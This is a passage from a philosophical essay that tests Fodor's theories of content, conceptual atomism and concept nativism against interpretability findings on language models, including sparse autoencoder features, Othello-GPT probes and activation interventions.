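Fodor's reply to the problem of barks and glimpses is that the list of possible stimuli is open-ended. A similar reply can be made for models, since F might respond to "dog", "hound", the French "chien", a description of a wagging tail and, in some models, a photograph. Goldstein and Levinstein cite work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that found the same core features active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese. Circuitry specific to each language handled only the final step of translation.

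How far features survive such changes is an empirical question. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used the fact that Serbian has two native scripts, Latin and Cyrillic, and that software can convert one into the other without loss. He took 300 professionally translated sentences from news, children's books and travel guides, each in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts. For each version he included the original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, which made 3,600 texts. He ran these through Gemma-3-27B, an open model, and used sparse autoencoders to identify the features active at the end of each text at every layer.

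Karne measured the overlap between two texts by dividing the number of features active on both by the number active on at least one. If each text activates 14 features and they share 8, the overlap is 8/20, or 0.4. The average overlap was 0.73 when only the script changed, 0.63 when an English sentence was reworded, and 0.50 between Serbian and Russian in the same script. An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase share only their meaning, but their overlap was still 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. This is good evidence that many features respond to subject matter across very different strings of characters.

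In the second part of the study, Karne looked at individual features, using short labels from Neuronpedia, a public directory. Another language model writes these labels after reading the texts that activate a feature most strongly. Karne picked features active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, kept those whose labels described subject matter, and counted how often they were inactive on other versions of the same sentence. The gap between versions grew in the later layers of the 62-layer model.

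| Version of the sentence | Misses at layer 16 | Misses at layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian, original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 34.6% |

For example, a feature labelled "political leaders" was active on three versions of a news sentence about a leader's advice to developing countries but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. Karne chose features that already worked in English and Russian, which exaggerates the gap between those languages and Serbian. That choice can't explain the gap between the two Serbian scripts, where the miss rate at layer 53 was 1.35 times higher for Cyrillic. He suggests that features work best on the forms most common in training data. English is the main language of 40 to 45 per cent of the pages in a large web archive, and Serbian of less than 0.3 per cent.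 He also says that a more general feature may take over when a specific one is inactive.

These misses raise the disjunction problem in a new form. The feature could mean *political leaders* and fail on some Cyrillic sentences, or it could mean *political leaders, as mentioned in a familiar script* and make no mistake. On Fodor's theory, the misses are compatible with both contents, since his laws have to hold only often. The choice between them depends on whether the feature would still respond to Cyrillic sentences if it stopped responding to the familiar ones. Karne recorded which features were active but didn't block any connections to test this. Someone could run that experiment, though they would face Cummins's question about where to make the cut. Blocking the connections used only for English text might leave the response to Cyrillic unaffected, while blocking a later stage that both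 share would stop both responses.

Even if features responded perfectly to every paraphrase, the open-ended reply would have less force for a model than for a person. Fodor's list is open-ended because people's background beliefs keep changing. In a frozen model, whatever plays the part of background belief is either in the weights, which don't change, or in the prompt, which is part of the input. Apart from small rounding differences between computers, F has one value for each complete prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of up to 1,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 possible prompts. F is active on a definite subset of them, so the list is closed, though it is too long to write out.

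Fodor could answer that a list that long is no better than an endless one as the meaning of a simple symbol. But the theory's opponent doesn't need the list, because nearly all the prompts on it concern dogs, and *text about dogs* is a short and simple content. Fodor might then point out that "dog", "chien" and a wagging tail have no physical property in common, and that only dogs explain why F groups them together. That seems right as an explanation of how F came about, but it is again a fact about training, which the third condition excludes.

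Pictures change the result somewhat. Goldstein and Levinstein stress that many current models take images as well as text, so objections based on text alone apply to fewer and fewer systems. If a model has a camera, dogs can activate F even when every path from text is blocked, so the law about dogs no longer depends on the law about text. But the law about text still doesn't depend on the law about dogs. The camera therefore rules out text as the meaning of F, but it doesn't make F mean *dog*, because either no law is fundamental, as with barks and glimpses, or the fundamental law is about a broader class of inputs, such as *text or pictures of dogs*.

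### Setting the feature by hand

All the causes considered so far reach F through the input. Interventions don't. Take the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) from the earlier example and suppose it is F's. Adding three times this direction to any activation raises the reading by

0.6 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 2.4 = 3

whatever the text was about. If 3 is above the threshold and the reading was not negative to begin with, F becomes active on a recipe for soup.

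This is the model's version of Adams and Aizawa's objection about electrodes, and it is harder to answer. It is an empirical question whether a current would still produce a "cow" thought in a brain once cows no longer did, whereas the effect of the intervention in the model follows from the arithmetic that defines F's reading. Removing the law about dogs, or the law about text, couldn't change that effect. The second condition therefore fails for every content F might have.

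Fodor's word "actually" protects the theory less here than it did for people, because researchers routinely intervene on models. The actual causes of the features with the best experimental support include these interventions. As in the case of the surgeon's patient, F would lose its content as soon as researchers tested it by intervening on it.

A natural repair is to count only causes that arrive through the input. This boundary is sharper in a text-only model than in a person, because everything that enters the model enters as tokens. The repair also keeps most of the causes Fodor wanted to keep, since the question about Fido comes in as tokens, and so does the model's own earlier output, which the software feeds back in as it generates an answer.

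The repair answers the objection about interventions, but it needs a justification that doesn't mention meaning. The obvious justification is that the model is supposed to get its information through its input, but this brings back the functions that Fodor had abandoned. One could instead say that an intervention temporarily turns the network into a different system, to which the laws of the original don't apply. That avoids functions, but the weights don't change during the intervention, and the later layers process the altered numbers in the usual way.

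The repair also doesn't exclude every stray cause. A researcher might search for a string of nonsense characters that activates F through some accident of the weights. The string arrives through the input, and it might still activate F even if the word "dog" and all the usual descriptions no longer did. The repair doesn't bring F's content any closer to dogs either, because every cause it admits is text.

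### Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of Othello moves, is a simpler case because the rules of the game determine the whole situation. The model received sequences such as "F5 D6 C3 D3", with no description of the rules or the board, and learned to predict legal next moves. It evidently did not memorise its answers. Othello has four possible opening moves. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the researchers left every game with one particular opening move out of the training data, and the model was just as successful on those games.

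The probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank, but the same activations can be probed with other labels. Researchers call a piece "mine" if it belongs to the player about to move and "yours" if it belongs to the opponent, although the model predicts both players' moves. A black piece is "mine" when Black is about to move and "yours" one move later. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, report that the two labelling schemes yield very different results. They take this as a warning that a probe may reflect the researcher's concepts and miss the model's.

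Asymmetric dependence can help decide whether a state means *black* or *mine*. Suppose some state, S, is active whenever a square belongs to the player about to move. Black pieces cause S on Black's turns and white pieces cause it on White's turns, so each colour causes S often enough to satisfy the first condition. But if S meant *black*, the effect of white pieces would have to depend on the effect of black ones, and there is no reason it should. If S means *mine*, this problem doesn't arise, because a white piece on White's turn is another case of what S means. So if experiments show that a state follows the player and not the colour, the theory gives a clear reason to prefer *mine*.

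Fodor's theory is less helpful on whether S is about the board at all. If the rules changed so that the same moves left different pieces on the board, the frozen network would still respond to each list of moves as before. The moves keep their effect when their connection with the board changes, so they are the more fundamental cause. One can't reply that the possible lists are open-ended, because a game has at most 60 moves and the number of lists is therefore finite. The board also may not be a cause at all. A list of moves can describe a game that nobody has played with physical pieces, and the position is then an abstract object like a number, which Fodor's theory doesn't cover.

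The interventions provide the best evidence that S concerns the board. Even when an intervention set up a position that no legal sequence of moves could produce, the model predicted moves that would be legal there. If the activations meant only that a certain list of moves had been played, it is hard to see which list they could have meant after such a change. The later layers seem to treat each square as independently variable. However, this is evidence about what S does, and Fodor's three conditions concern only what causes S. His theory can count the interventions only as further cases of direct stimulation, which violate the second condition.

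### The conditions that Goldstein and Levinstein check

Goldstein and Levinstein apply two of Fodor's other requirements to language models. Both come from his 1975 work, before he proposed asymmetric dependence, and both concern what a state does once it is active.

The first is causal efficacy, which means that a representation has to affect what the system does. They take the Othello interventions as direct evidence that the model's representations do this. They propose a similar test for ordinary language. After "I ate these", a model should assign "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If a researcher edits the activation for "these" from plural to singular and "apple" becomes the more likely word, the model was using that activation to track grammatical number.

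The second requirement is that representations affect behaviour in ways that match ordinary patterns of reasoning. In one cited study, Musker and Pavlick gave GPT-4 short stories about someone who makes an object for wiping up a spill, and asked how well the word "mop" applied to the object. People care both about why an object was made and about what it is like, but its intended purpose matters less once they know what it is like. GPT-4's judgements followed a similar pattern. Other results are less favourable. Some models that have learned a fact in the form "A is B" fail when asked about it as "B is A", and Othello-GPT may choose its moves partly by using thousands of narrow rules.

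Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the evidence for representation is strong overall, but concede that there may be no determinate fact about how closely a system must match ordinary reasoning to count as representing anything. Their two checks also leave largely open which content an activation has. An activation that means *dog* and one that means *text about dogs* could have the same effects on the next word and take part in much the same inferences.

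They don't test for asymmetric dependence in their replies to the causal theories. One reply appeals to the causal chain from cats through text to activations. Fodor's theory is compatible with that chain, but on his theory what the activations represent depends on which link is fundamental. The other reply is that something can be represented without causing its representation. They borrow Stampe's example of a barometer, which represents a coming storm because a fall in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. But the storm fails Fodor's first condition because it doesn't cause the reading, so on his theory the best remaining candidate for what the reading represents is the fall in pressure.

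## Conceptual atomism and the view that relations among concepts fix content

Asymmetric dependence is a theory of how a symbol gets its content from things outside the mind. But anyone with the concept *dog* also connects it with other concepts, such as by believing that dogs are animals and that they bark. A dog feature in a language model likewise affects and responds to many other features. In *Concepts*, Fodor (1998) argued that no such connections are part of a concept's content, and admitted that hardly anyone else in cognitive science agreed. The main rival view is that content depends on these connections. The dispute matters especially for a text-only model, which has many internal connections but at best indirect links with the world.

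### Concepts without parts

According to conceptual atomism, most concepts that people express with a single word have no parts. *Brown cow* has the parts *brown* and *cow*, but *cow* isn't made of anything simpler.

On an older view, which Fodor held in the 1960s, many of these concepts are made up of simpler concepts that define them. *Bachelor* would consist of *unmarried*, *adult* and *man*, and *kill* of *cause* and *die*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments that helped to change his mind. Negations make sentences harder to understand. If "bachelor" contains a hidden "not married", then "Nearly all the men here are bachelors, so few have wives" should be about as hard to understand as the same sentence with "not married". Fodor and his colleagues found that sentences with "bachelors" were easier. This suggests that people don't work through a definition each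 time they hear the word, though they might still store one that they rarely use.

Fodor's main argument concerns how concepts combine. Anyone who can think that the book is to the left of the cup can also think that the cup is to the left of the book, and people can form new thoughts without limit. He explains both facts by compositionality, the principle that the content of a complex thought depends only on the contents of its parts and their arrangement. So the content of *pet* must combine with the content of *fish* to give the content of *pet fish*.

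Many psychologists have identified a concept with a prototype, a set of features that typical instances have. A typical pet is a dog and a typical fish is a trout, but a typical pet fish is a goldfish, and nobody could work that out from the prototypes for "pet" and "fish". So prototypes don't combine in the way Fodor requires. People may still use them to sort things quickly, since the argument counts only against treating the prototype as the concept.

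Fodor accepted that people need some knowledge of dogs before their *dog* symbol can respond to dogs, but he regarded this knowledge as machinery that keeps the symbol connected with dogs. A blind person may recognise dogs by their bark and a sighted person by their shape, but if both symbols have the right connection with dogs, both mean *dog*. The person's other beliefs, however strange, don't change what the symbol means. The philosopher George Berkeley thought that chairs were mental, and Fodor found it absurd to conclude that Berkeley must have lacked the concept *chair* or the concept *mental*.

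Atomism has more trouble with pairs of concepts that refer to the same thing. If a symbol's content is just what it refers to, *water* and *H2O* have the same content, so content can't distinguish believing that a glass holds water from believing that it holds H2O. Fodor later answered that the two concepts differ as symbols, since only *H2O* has a part that stands for hydrogen. On this view, the form of the symbols distinguishes beliefs that refer to the same things.

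### Meaning as a place in a network

The rival view, conceptual role semantics, holds that a concept's content depends on its inferential and other relations to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, illustrate it with postage stamps. A stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only as an online record. It would still be a stamp because of its role, which is that people pay for it so that someone will deliver a letter. When credit cards changed what counts as payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them. Similarly, people know how force relates to mass and acceleration, though few can say what force ultimately is.

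The best-known objection is that there is no natural way to separate the inferences that fix a concept's content from those that don't. Suppose Ana believes that dogs are dangerous and Ben believes that they aren't. If every inference a person draws from *dog* helps to fix its content, Ana and Ben have different concepts, so when Ben says "Dogs aren't dangerous", he is talking about something else and doesn't contradict her. Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, add that on this view nobody could ever change their mind, since a new belief would alter the concepts in the old one. The same reasoning implies that no two language models share a concept, and that a single weight update could replace all of a model's concepts.

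Counting only the inferences that belong to a word's meaning, such as the one from "cow" to "animal", would require a principled way to separate them from inferences that reflect general knowledge. Many philosophers, following W. V. Quine, doubt that there is one. Fodor imagines two minds that both infer "mammal" from "whale", one as a matter of meaning and the other as general knowledge, and asks what else would differ between them.

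Fodor and Lepore also argue that inferential roles don't combine the way contents do. Suppose Ana believes that there are 1,000 cows and 1,000 brown things, that ten of the cows are brown, and that, of all these things, only the ten brown cows are dangerous. Ben accepts the same totals but thinks the dangerous ones are ten black cows and ten brown bears.

| Probability of being dangerous | Ana | Ben |
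|---|---|---|
| A cow | 1% | 1% |
| A brown thing | 1% | 1% |
| A brown cow | 100% | 0% |

The first two rows agree and the third doesn't, so the probabilities for *cow* and *brown* don't determine the probability for *brown cow*. A defender of conceptual role can answer that Ana would also infer danger from two separate thoughts, that something is brown and that it is a cow. This disposition is part of the roles of *brown* and *cow*, so the role of *brown cow* follows from theirs. The answer works only because it lets Ana's beliefs about brown cows affect the content of *cow*, which brings back the first objection.

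Some philosophers hold that the line between meaning and general knowledge exists even if thinkers can't find it by reflection. People agree widely on which inferences seem true by definition, and this agreement needs an explanation. Fodor explained it by saying that some beliefs are merely very central to how people think.

Another reply is that two people's concepts need only have similar contents, not identical ones. Fodor and Lepore objected that linking *dog* with *animal* makes Ana's and Ben's concepts similar only if the two already share *animal*. In 1998 the philosopher Paul Churchland answered that we can compare two neural networks by giving them the same inputs, measuring the distances between the resulting activations within each network, and checking whether the two sets of distances match. This method doesn't assume shared concepts, but it uses the inputs to decide which states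 to compare, so the result no longer depends on internal relations alone.

One could also accept that all of a concept's relations help fix its content. Rapaport, in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, holds that the meaning of an expression is its role in the complete system of expressions. A system's contents could then be determinate, since it has one complete set of relations, but no English sentence would state them exactly. "The model believes that dogs bark" would at best be a close translation, and several translations might be equally close.

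### What the octopus lacks

Piantadosi and Hill wrote partly in reply to Bender and Koller's thought experiment about an octopus that takes over one side of a telegraph conversation between two islanders. Bender and Koller's claim about behaviour was that the octopus would fail when an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that current language models often answer such questions plausibly, and in their own version the islanders may never notice the substitution. Bender and Koller's claim about meaning doesn't depend on such failures. However well the octopus replies, it couldn't pick out a coconut if one floated past, because it has only ever related signals to other signals.

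Piantadosi and Hill accept this but deny that it shows a lack of meaning, because they treat reference as one optional aspect of a concept's role. People understand "justice", which has no obvious object to point at, and "perpetual motion machine", which can't have one. The word "water" had meaning before anyone knew that water was H2O. Similarly, the octopus has some parts of the role of *coconut* but lacks others, such as what coconuts look like.

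Piantadosi and Hill also explain how models could learn these roles from text. People's concepts shape what they write, so text carries information about how the concepts are related, much as the moon's movements carry information about gravity. Whether training recovers these relations is an empirical question. As evidence that it can, they cite work in which models' word vectors reproduced scales such as small to big and safe to dangerous, though they claim only a partial match with human concepts.

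Others reply that a model can borrow reference from the people who wrote its training text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to how someone who has never seen the Andromeda galaxy can still refer to it by name. In a 2022 survey on the underlying question, about half of the researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

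An atomist should also be wary of the octopus argument, though for another reason. Fodor denied that having a concept consists in being able to recognise its instances, so failing to pick out a coconut wouldn't by itself show that the octopus lacks *coconut*. To have the concept, the octopus would need internal states that depend on coconuts in a suitable way. A text-only model seems to fail that condition because its states depend most directly on text. The model's internal relations can still be useful evidence. If a feature has strong links with features for barking, leads and puppies, *dog* is a sensible first guess about its content. But for an atomist, these links could all change without changing what the feature means, as long as its link with the world stayed the same.

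### A swap that leaves every relation in place

If relations alone fix content, two different assignments of content should never fit the same relations. A small counterexample from logic uses four symbols, A, B, K and L, where K and L each combine two values into one. Piantadosi and Hill say that a symbol means *and* only if it combines in the right way with symbols for true and false. The left column below lists all the rules for the four symbols, ignoring the order of the two values.

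| Rule | A = true, B = false, K = and, L = or | A = false, B = true, K = or, L = and |
|---|---|---|
| A K A gives A | true and true is true | false or false is false |
| A K B gives B | true and false is false | false or true is true |
| B K B gives B | false and false is false | true or true is true |
| A L A gives A | true or true is true | false and false is false |
| A L B gives A | true or false is true | false and true is false |
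| B L B gives B | false or false is false | true and true is true |

Every rule is correct on both interpretations. Adding a symbol for *not* doesn't settle which one is right, because *not* swaps true and false on both. Nothing in the system's internal relations makes K mean *and* rather than *or*.

Most networks of concepts are less symmetrical than this one. Exchanging *dog* and *cat* would require exchanging barking and miaowing too, and so on through the rest of the network. With enough connections, there may be no swap that works while the relations keep their meanings. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, cites evidence of this kind. Researchers have matched the word vectors of two languages by their geometry alone and used the match to translate words. That would hardly be possible if many different matches fitted equally well.

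However, this assumes that closeness between vectors means the same thing in both languages. If the meaning of the relations is open too, rival interpretations are possible again. Suppose three states p, q and r come in a fixed order. They could stand for Oslo, Paris and Cairo, ordered from north to south, or equally well for Paris, Oslo and Cairo, in reverse alphabetical order. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a general version of this problem against Bertrand Russell. Given enough objects, one can always find some relation among them with the required pattern, so the claim that a structure matches the world implies little more than how many things there are. Excluding the unwanted relations requires a reason that doesn't come from the structure itself.

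Søgaard recognises that matching a model's states with another model's, or with a database, establishes only what he calls weak reference, which is reference to another representation of the world. He thinks the place of a model's words in human communication also helps connect them with the world itself.

### Giving and asking for reasons

We can break the tie between *true* and *false* by looking at what speakers do. People generally assert what they take to be true, so if a speaker asserts sentences with value A and withdraws those that turn out to have value B, A is the better candidate for *true*. The internal relations among concepts don't include this difference, because asserting and withdrawing are public acts.

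Robert Brandom and other inferentialists explain meaning through the commitments and entitlements that speakers have when they make claims. Someone who asserts that a patient is allergic to penicillin takes on a commitment, and loses the entitlement to the claim if colleagues ask for evidence and there is none. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that language models have no such commitments or entitlements. People assess the outputs, decide whether to rely on them and answer for the consequences. A chatbot may apologise for a mistake and correct it, but Fenoglio holds that no such behaviour, however sophisticated, could give it the social standing that commitments and entitlements require. He leaves open whether future institutions could give it that standing.

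This is a serious objection to treating a model's sentences as assertions, but it applies less clearly to the model's internal states. If content required a place in a practice of giving reasons, babies and most animals would have no contentful states, and a network could acquire content without changing at all, because a court began to treat its statements as commitments. Some inferentialists accept the consequence for babies and animals, but few researchers who study animal perception or navigation would.

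Millière and Buckner raise a more modest doubt about whether a model's states have conceptual roles at all. The philosopher Ned Block, who developed the theory in the 1980s, required roles that connect what a creature senses with what it does, and a text-only model has neither senses nor a body. Correlations learned from next-token prediction may also not amount to inferences, since a model can link "smoke" with "fire" without treating one as a reason to believe the other. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* adds that the theory traditionally requires sensitivity to how concepts combine, so similarity between vectors isn't enough.

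Even some sympathetic accounts appeal to more than text. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes that inferentialism relies on some interaction with the world, such as pointing at an animal and saying "This is a cat". *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* goes further and denies meaning even to a model's "and", although conceptual role is most plausible as an account of meaning for words of that kind.

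### Colours, directions and capital cities

The debate about structure grew out of experiments with older models. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues subtracted the vector for "man" from the one for "king", added the one for "woman" and got a vector close to the one for "queen". In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the activations that colour words produced in three text-only models with a standard map of how colours look to people. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. The match was statistically significant but modest.

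Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick then tested whether a model could connect its colour and direction words with a simple world. They described small grids in text, showed models examples of a few directions and asked about directions the examples had left out. Smaller models struggled, but the largest version of GPT-3 generalised to several of the missing directions. It could also learn from rotated grids, where the words kept their relations to one another but pointed in new directions. One would expect this if the model's structure recorded how the directions were related and the examples settled which word went with which direction.

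Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark later used linear probes to read the locations of places and the dates of events from a model's activations. Williams argues that such correspondences don't establish content on their own. Distances among patterns in a frog's brain might match distances among asteroids in another galaxy by chance. A more plausible explanation than chance is that a model captures only how people use colour words. That use reflects how the colours look, so the model would match the colours as well.

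Williams holds that a correspondence fixes content only if the system exploits it. The system's processing must be sensitive to the internal relation, and the match with the outside structure must help to explain the system's success. Jack Merullo and colleagues found evidence of such sensitivity in how models answer questions about capitals. At certain layers, the models added a particular vector, which changed the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing a prompt about China, the model favoured "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so adding this vector can't be the whole mechanism.

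Whether the match explains the model's success depends on whether success means answering correctly or predicting the next word. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard, "Warsaw" would be the wrong answer to a question about the capital but still the most likely next word. Williams uses the model's training to decide which standard applies.

He also proposes an experiment to separate geography from word statistics. Text may link Australia more strongly with Sydney than with Canberra, and Nigeria more strongly with Lagos than with Abuja. Researchers could alter a model's activations to fit the true capitals better, and separately to fit the common word pairings better, then see which change helps more. Yida Chen and colleagues ran part of such a test in 2023. Pushing activations away from a city's real position made two models much worse at naming its country. But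 the researchers didn't test the rival structure of word pairings, and they scored the answers for truth although both models had been trained only to predict text.

A later experiment gives clearer evidence that models use structure of this kind. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, found that two open models arranged the days of the week in a circle. The models used the circle to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and intervening on it changed their answers as expected. This supports the claim that relations among a model's states affect what it does, but it also illustrates the permutation problem. If each point on the circle stood for the day after the one we assign to it, every calculation about days would still be correct. The points' links to the words "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on rule out that interpretation,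 but those links are not relations within the circle.

### Are sparse autoencoder features atoms?

If a language model had conceptual atoms, one would want a list of them. Sparse autoencoders can seem to provide one, in the form of their dictionaries of directions. Written out, the reconstruction of an activation x is a weighted sum of those directions,

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + ... + aₙdₙ

where n may be 100,000 or more. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and keeps nearly all the weights a₁ to aₙ at zero for any one input. An activation on a sentence about a dog in the snow might then use only a few dozen directions, including one for dogs and one for snow.

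The entries change with the size of the dictionary, an effect that researchers at Anthropic named feature splitting in 2023. Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The smallest had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two and the largest had eleven. There is no obvious size at which the entries become the model's own concepts. In a larger dictionary, a general feature can also miss some of the cases it appears to cover. Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found features that seemed to stand for words beginning with a certain letter but stayed inactive on some of those words, because a more specific feature activated instead.

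Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, directly tested whether features have parts. They trained a second autoencoder on the directions found by the first. Many directions broke down into simpler ones. The direction for Einstein, for example, broke down into a combination that included *scientist*, *Germany* and *famous person*.

The features a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on the random numbers its training starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only those numbers. With about 131,000 entries for one layer of Llama 3 8B, two runs shared only 30 per cent of their features. Older designs were more stable. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song and colleagues, 2025) reports an average similarity of 0.80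 between matched directions from different runs, where 1 is a perfect match. That figure isn't directly comparable with a count of shared features, but it suggests that some of the instability comes from the method.

These results make it hard to treat any one dictionary as an inventory of a model's concepts. They don't refute atomism about the model, because atoms might exist that the method fails to isolate. An atomist can also accept the Einstein result by allowing that a symbol's direction is a sum of other directions while denying that its content is a sum of their contents. *Famous German-born scientist* doesn't define Einstein, since it also fits Max Planck, and a person could think about Einstein without knowing that he was famous. For Fodor, something is part of a concept only if nobody can have the concept without the part. To show that *famous person* is part of the model's Einstein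 concept, a researcher would have to show that the model can't use its Einstein feature once the direction for *famous person* is gone, and breaking a vector into a sum doesn't show that.

Even a stable list of atoms would leave out how they combine. "Jerry loves Paul" and "Paul loves Jerry" could activate the same entries for Jerry, Paul and love, so a model has to attach each person to a role to represent who loves whom. Millière and Buckner report that researchers have found models doing this on some simple tasks, using extra vectors that tie an object to its attributes. Such vectors are closer than a list of atoms to the grammar Fodor thought a language of thought must have, but they carry no information about which person in the world "Jerry" names.

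## Whether concepts can be learned, and how far learning narrows their content

If most concepts have no parts, as atomists hold, it is hard to see how anyone could learn one, and Fodor argued in 1975 that nobody does. The argument matters for language models because their weights start as random numbers, so any content their states have must come from training. Even if training can give a model new concepts, it may not settle which concepts they are.

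### Fodor's argument against learning

Laurence and Margolis (2002), in *Radical Concept Nativism*, retell the kind of psychology experiment that Fodor used as an illustration. A subject sorts cards into those that are "flurg" and those that aren't, and the experimenter tells her whether each answer is right. She might first guess that "flurg" means *circle*, find out that a red circle isn't flurg, and eventually settle on *green*. She has learned what the word means, but she could only make the correct guess because she already had the concept *green*. Fodor generalised from such cases:

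1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about what it applies to and test them against experience.
2. If a concept has no parts, a learner can't state the right hypothesis about it without already using that concept.
3. So nobody can learn a concept that has no parts.
4. Most concepts that people express with a single word have no parts.
5. So people don't learn most of these concepts.

The second premise doesn't apply to a concept with parts, because someone who has *green* and *square* can combine them into *green or square*. Fodor concluded that nearly all other concepts are innate, even *carburettor*. Laurence and Margolis point out that an adult knows at least 60,000 words, and that Fodor's view also requires innate concepts for all the words people might yet invent. Fodor held that experience only triggers these concepts, without being evidence for anything. Putnam objected that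 evolution couldn't have prepared our ancestors for carburettors. Laurence and Margolis reply that this is a reason to reject Fodor's conclusion but doesn't show which premise is false.

Fodor thought there was no serious alternative to the first premise. *Nativism rationalism and empiricism* (2014) quotes his remark that theories of learning explain how experience determines what people believe, not how they acquire concepts. Such theories describe how someone who already has the concept *green* comes to believe that flurg things are green.

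Fodor later decided that he didn't need the fourth premise. In the symposium transcript *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005), he argued that even *bachelor* is unlearnable. To test the hypothesis that bachelors are unmarried men, a person has to think about unmarried men, and anyone who can do that already has the concept. In *LOT 2* (2008), he called the idea of concept learning confused. But he no longer inferred that concepts are innate, since a person could acquire a concept by some process other than learning, much as a duckling imprints on its mother.

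This stronger version is easier to resist. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, describe a dancer who missed the class on a Scottish dance with eight moves. She watches the others, builds up a description of the sequence and corrects it until she realises she has left out a single move, and only then puts the complete description together. She had evidence for the description before she had the complex concept, so the process isn't circular. The example doesn't show how concepts without parts could be learned.

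### Doorknobs and prototypes

If experience only triggers concepts, it is puzzling that doorknobs trigger the concept *doorknob*, since anything could be a trigger and seeing a giraffe might have worked just as well. Fodor had ruled out the obvious explanation, that doorknobs provide evidence about doorknobs.

Fodor's answer in *Concepts* (1998), as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, was that to be a doorknob is to be the kind of thing that minds like ours "lock" on to after experience with typical doorknobs. A mind locks on to a property when one of its symbols comes to stand in the relation to that property that makes it the symbol's content. If Fodor is right about doorknobs, it is no coincidence that people acquire the concept *doorknob* from meeting typical ones. He added that what is innate might then be the mechanism that does the locking, and that perhaps there are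 no innate ideas at all. Laurence and Margolis find this ingenious but unnecessary. They think people acquire the concept from doorknobs because doorknobs display the features that people use to recognise them.

In *LOT 2* Fodor divided acquisition into two stages. A person first learns a prototype by picking up statistical regularities in experience. A brain process that involves no inference then leads from the prototype to the concept. Margolis and Laurence object that if learning always means testing hypotheses, and testing them is circular, as Fodor argued, then people can't learn prototypes either. If people can learn prototypes some other way, perhaps they can learn concepts that way too.

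Margolis and Laurence also point to colour words. The best examples of a basic colour are much the same across cultures, but the boundaries between colours vary. People with the same prototype can therefore end up with different concepts, so something besides the prototype has to determine where each concept stops applying.

### Zebras and numbers

Margolis's own account, which he first developed in the 1990s, starts from asymmetric dependence, the theory that a symbol means *zebra* if other things cause it only because zebras do. Something in the person's mind must keep this relation in place, which Margolis calls a sustaining mechanism. A child who sees zebras stores their shape, stripes and movements and links them to a new symbol. She also tends to assume that animals of one kind share a hidden nature, so if a horse in poor light sets off the symbol, she will take back her judgement once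 she learns it was a horse. Because of this tendency, horses set off the symbol only because zebras do. She never states a hypothesis about what *zebra* applies to.

Fodor replied that the child learns a theory about zebras and merely acquires the concept as a result. He argued that the ancient Greeks could think about stars although they took them for holes in the heavens, and that a blow to the head might give someone a theory without any learning. Margolis and Laurence answer that Fodor claimed concept learning was impossible, so a few strange cases can't support him. They don't define learning, but they say that in typical cases the mind changes in response to its surroundings, the mechanism responsible has the function of changing in that way, and what the person learns is related in content to what she experienced.

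At the 2005 symposium, the psychologist Jean Mandler also argued against the first premise, on the ground that a newborn has no concepts in which to state a hypothesis. She proposed that infants redescribe what they see using about 16 innate notions of space and motion. A first concept of *animal* would be something like a thing that starts moving by itself, moves rhythmically and reacts to other things from a distance. Her account still requires a small stock of innate notions, and Fodor would deny that such a description is the concept *animal*.

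Susan Carey (2009), in *The Origin of Concepts*, took the harder case of number. Many two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four" without knowing what the words mean. A child asked for some number of toys at first gets only "one" right. Months later she manages "two", and later still "three". Then she works out how counting is connected with quantity, and can hand over any number of toys she can count to. Carey holds that infants can keep track of about three objects and can roughly compare larger collections, but have no way to represent exactly seven. On her account, the recited words are at first placeholder symbols that have only an order. The child notices that, for the first few words, the next word goes with one more object, and extends the pattern to the rest of the list. Carey calls this bootstrapping. The philosopher Ned Block described a similar experience from his first physics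 course, where he learned "force", "mass" and "energy" together by learning how to use them, without defining any of them in words he already knew.

Fodor replies that the child couldn't notice the pattern unless she could already think *one more* about any number. Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, raise a problem about determinacy. The first few number words also fit a system in which the numbers eventually start again, like the hours on a clock. The pattern doesn't rule this out, so to conclude that there is always a new number, the child must either have other evidence or be inclined to extend the pattern in the usual way.

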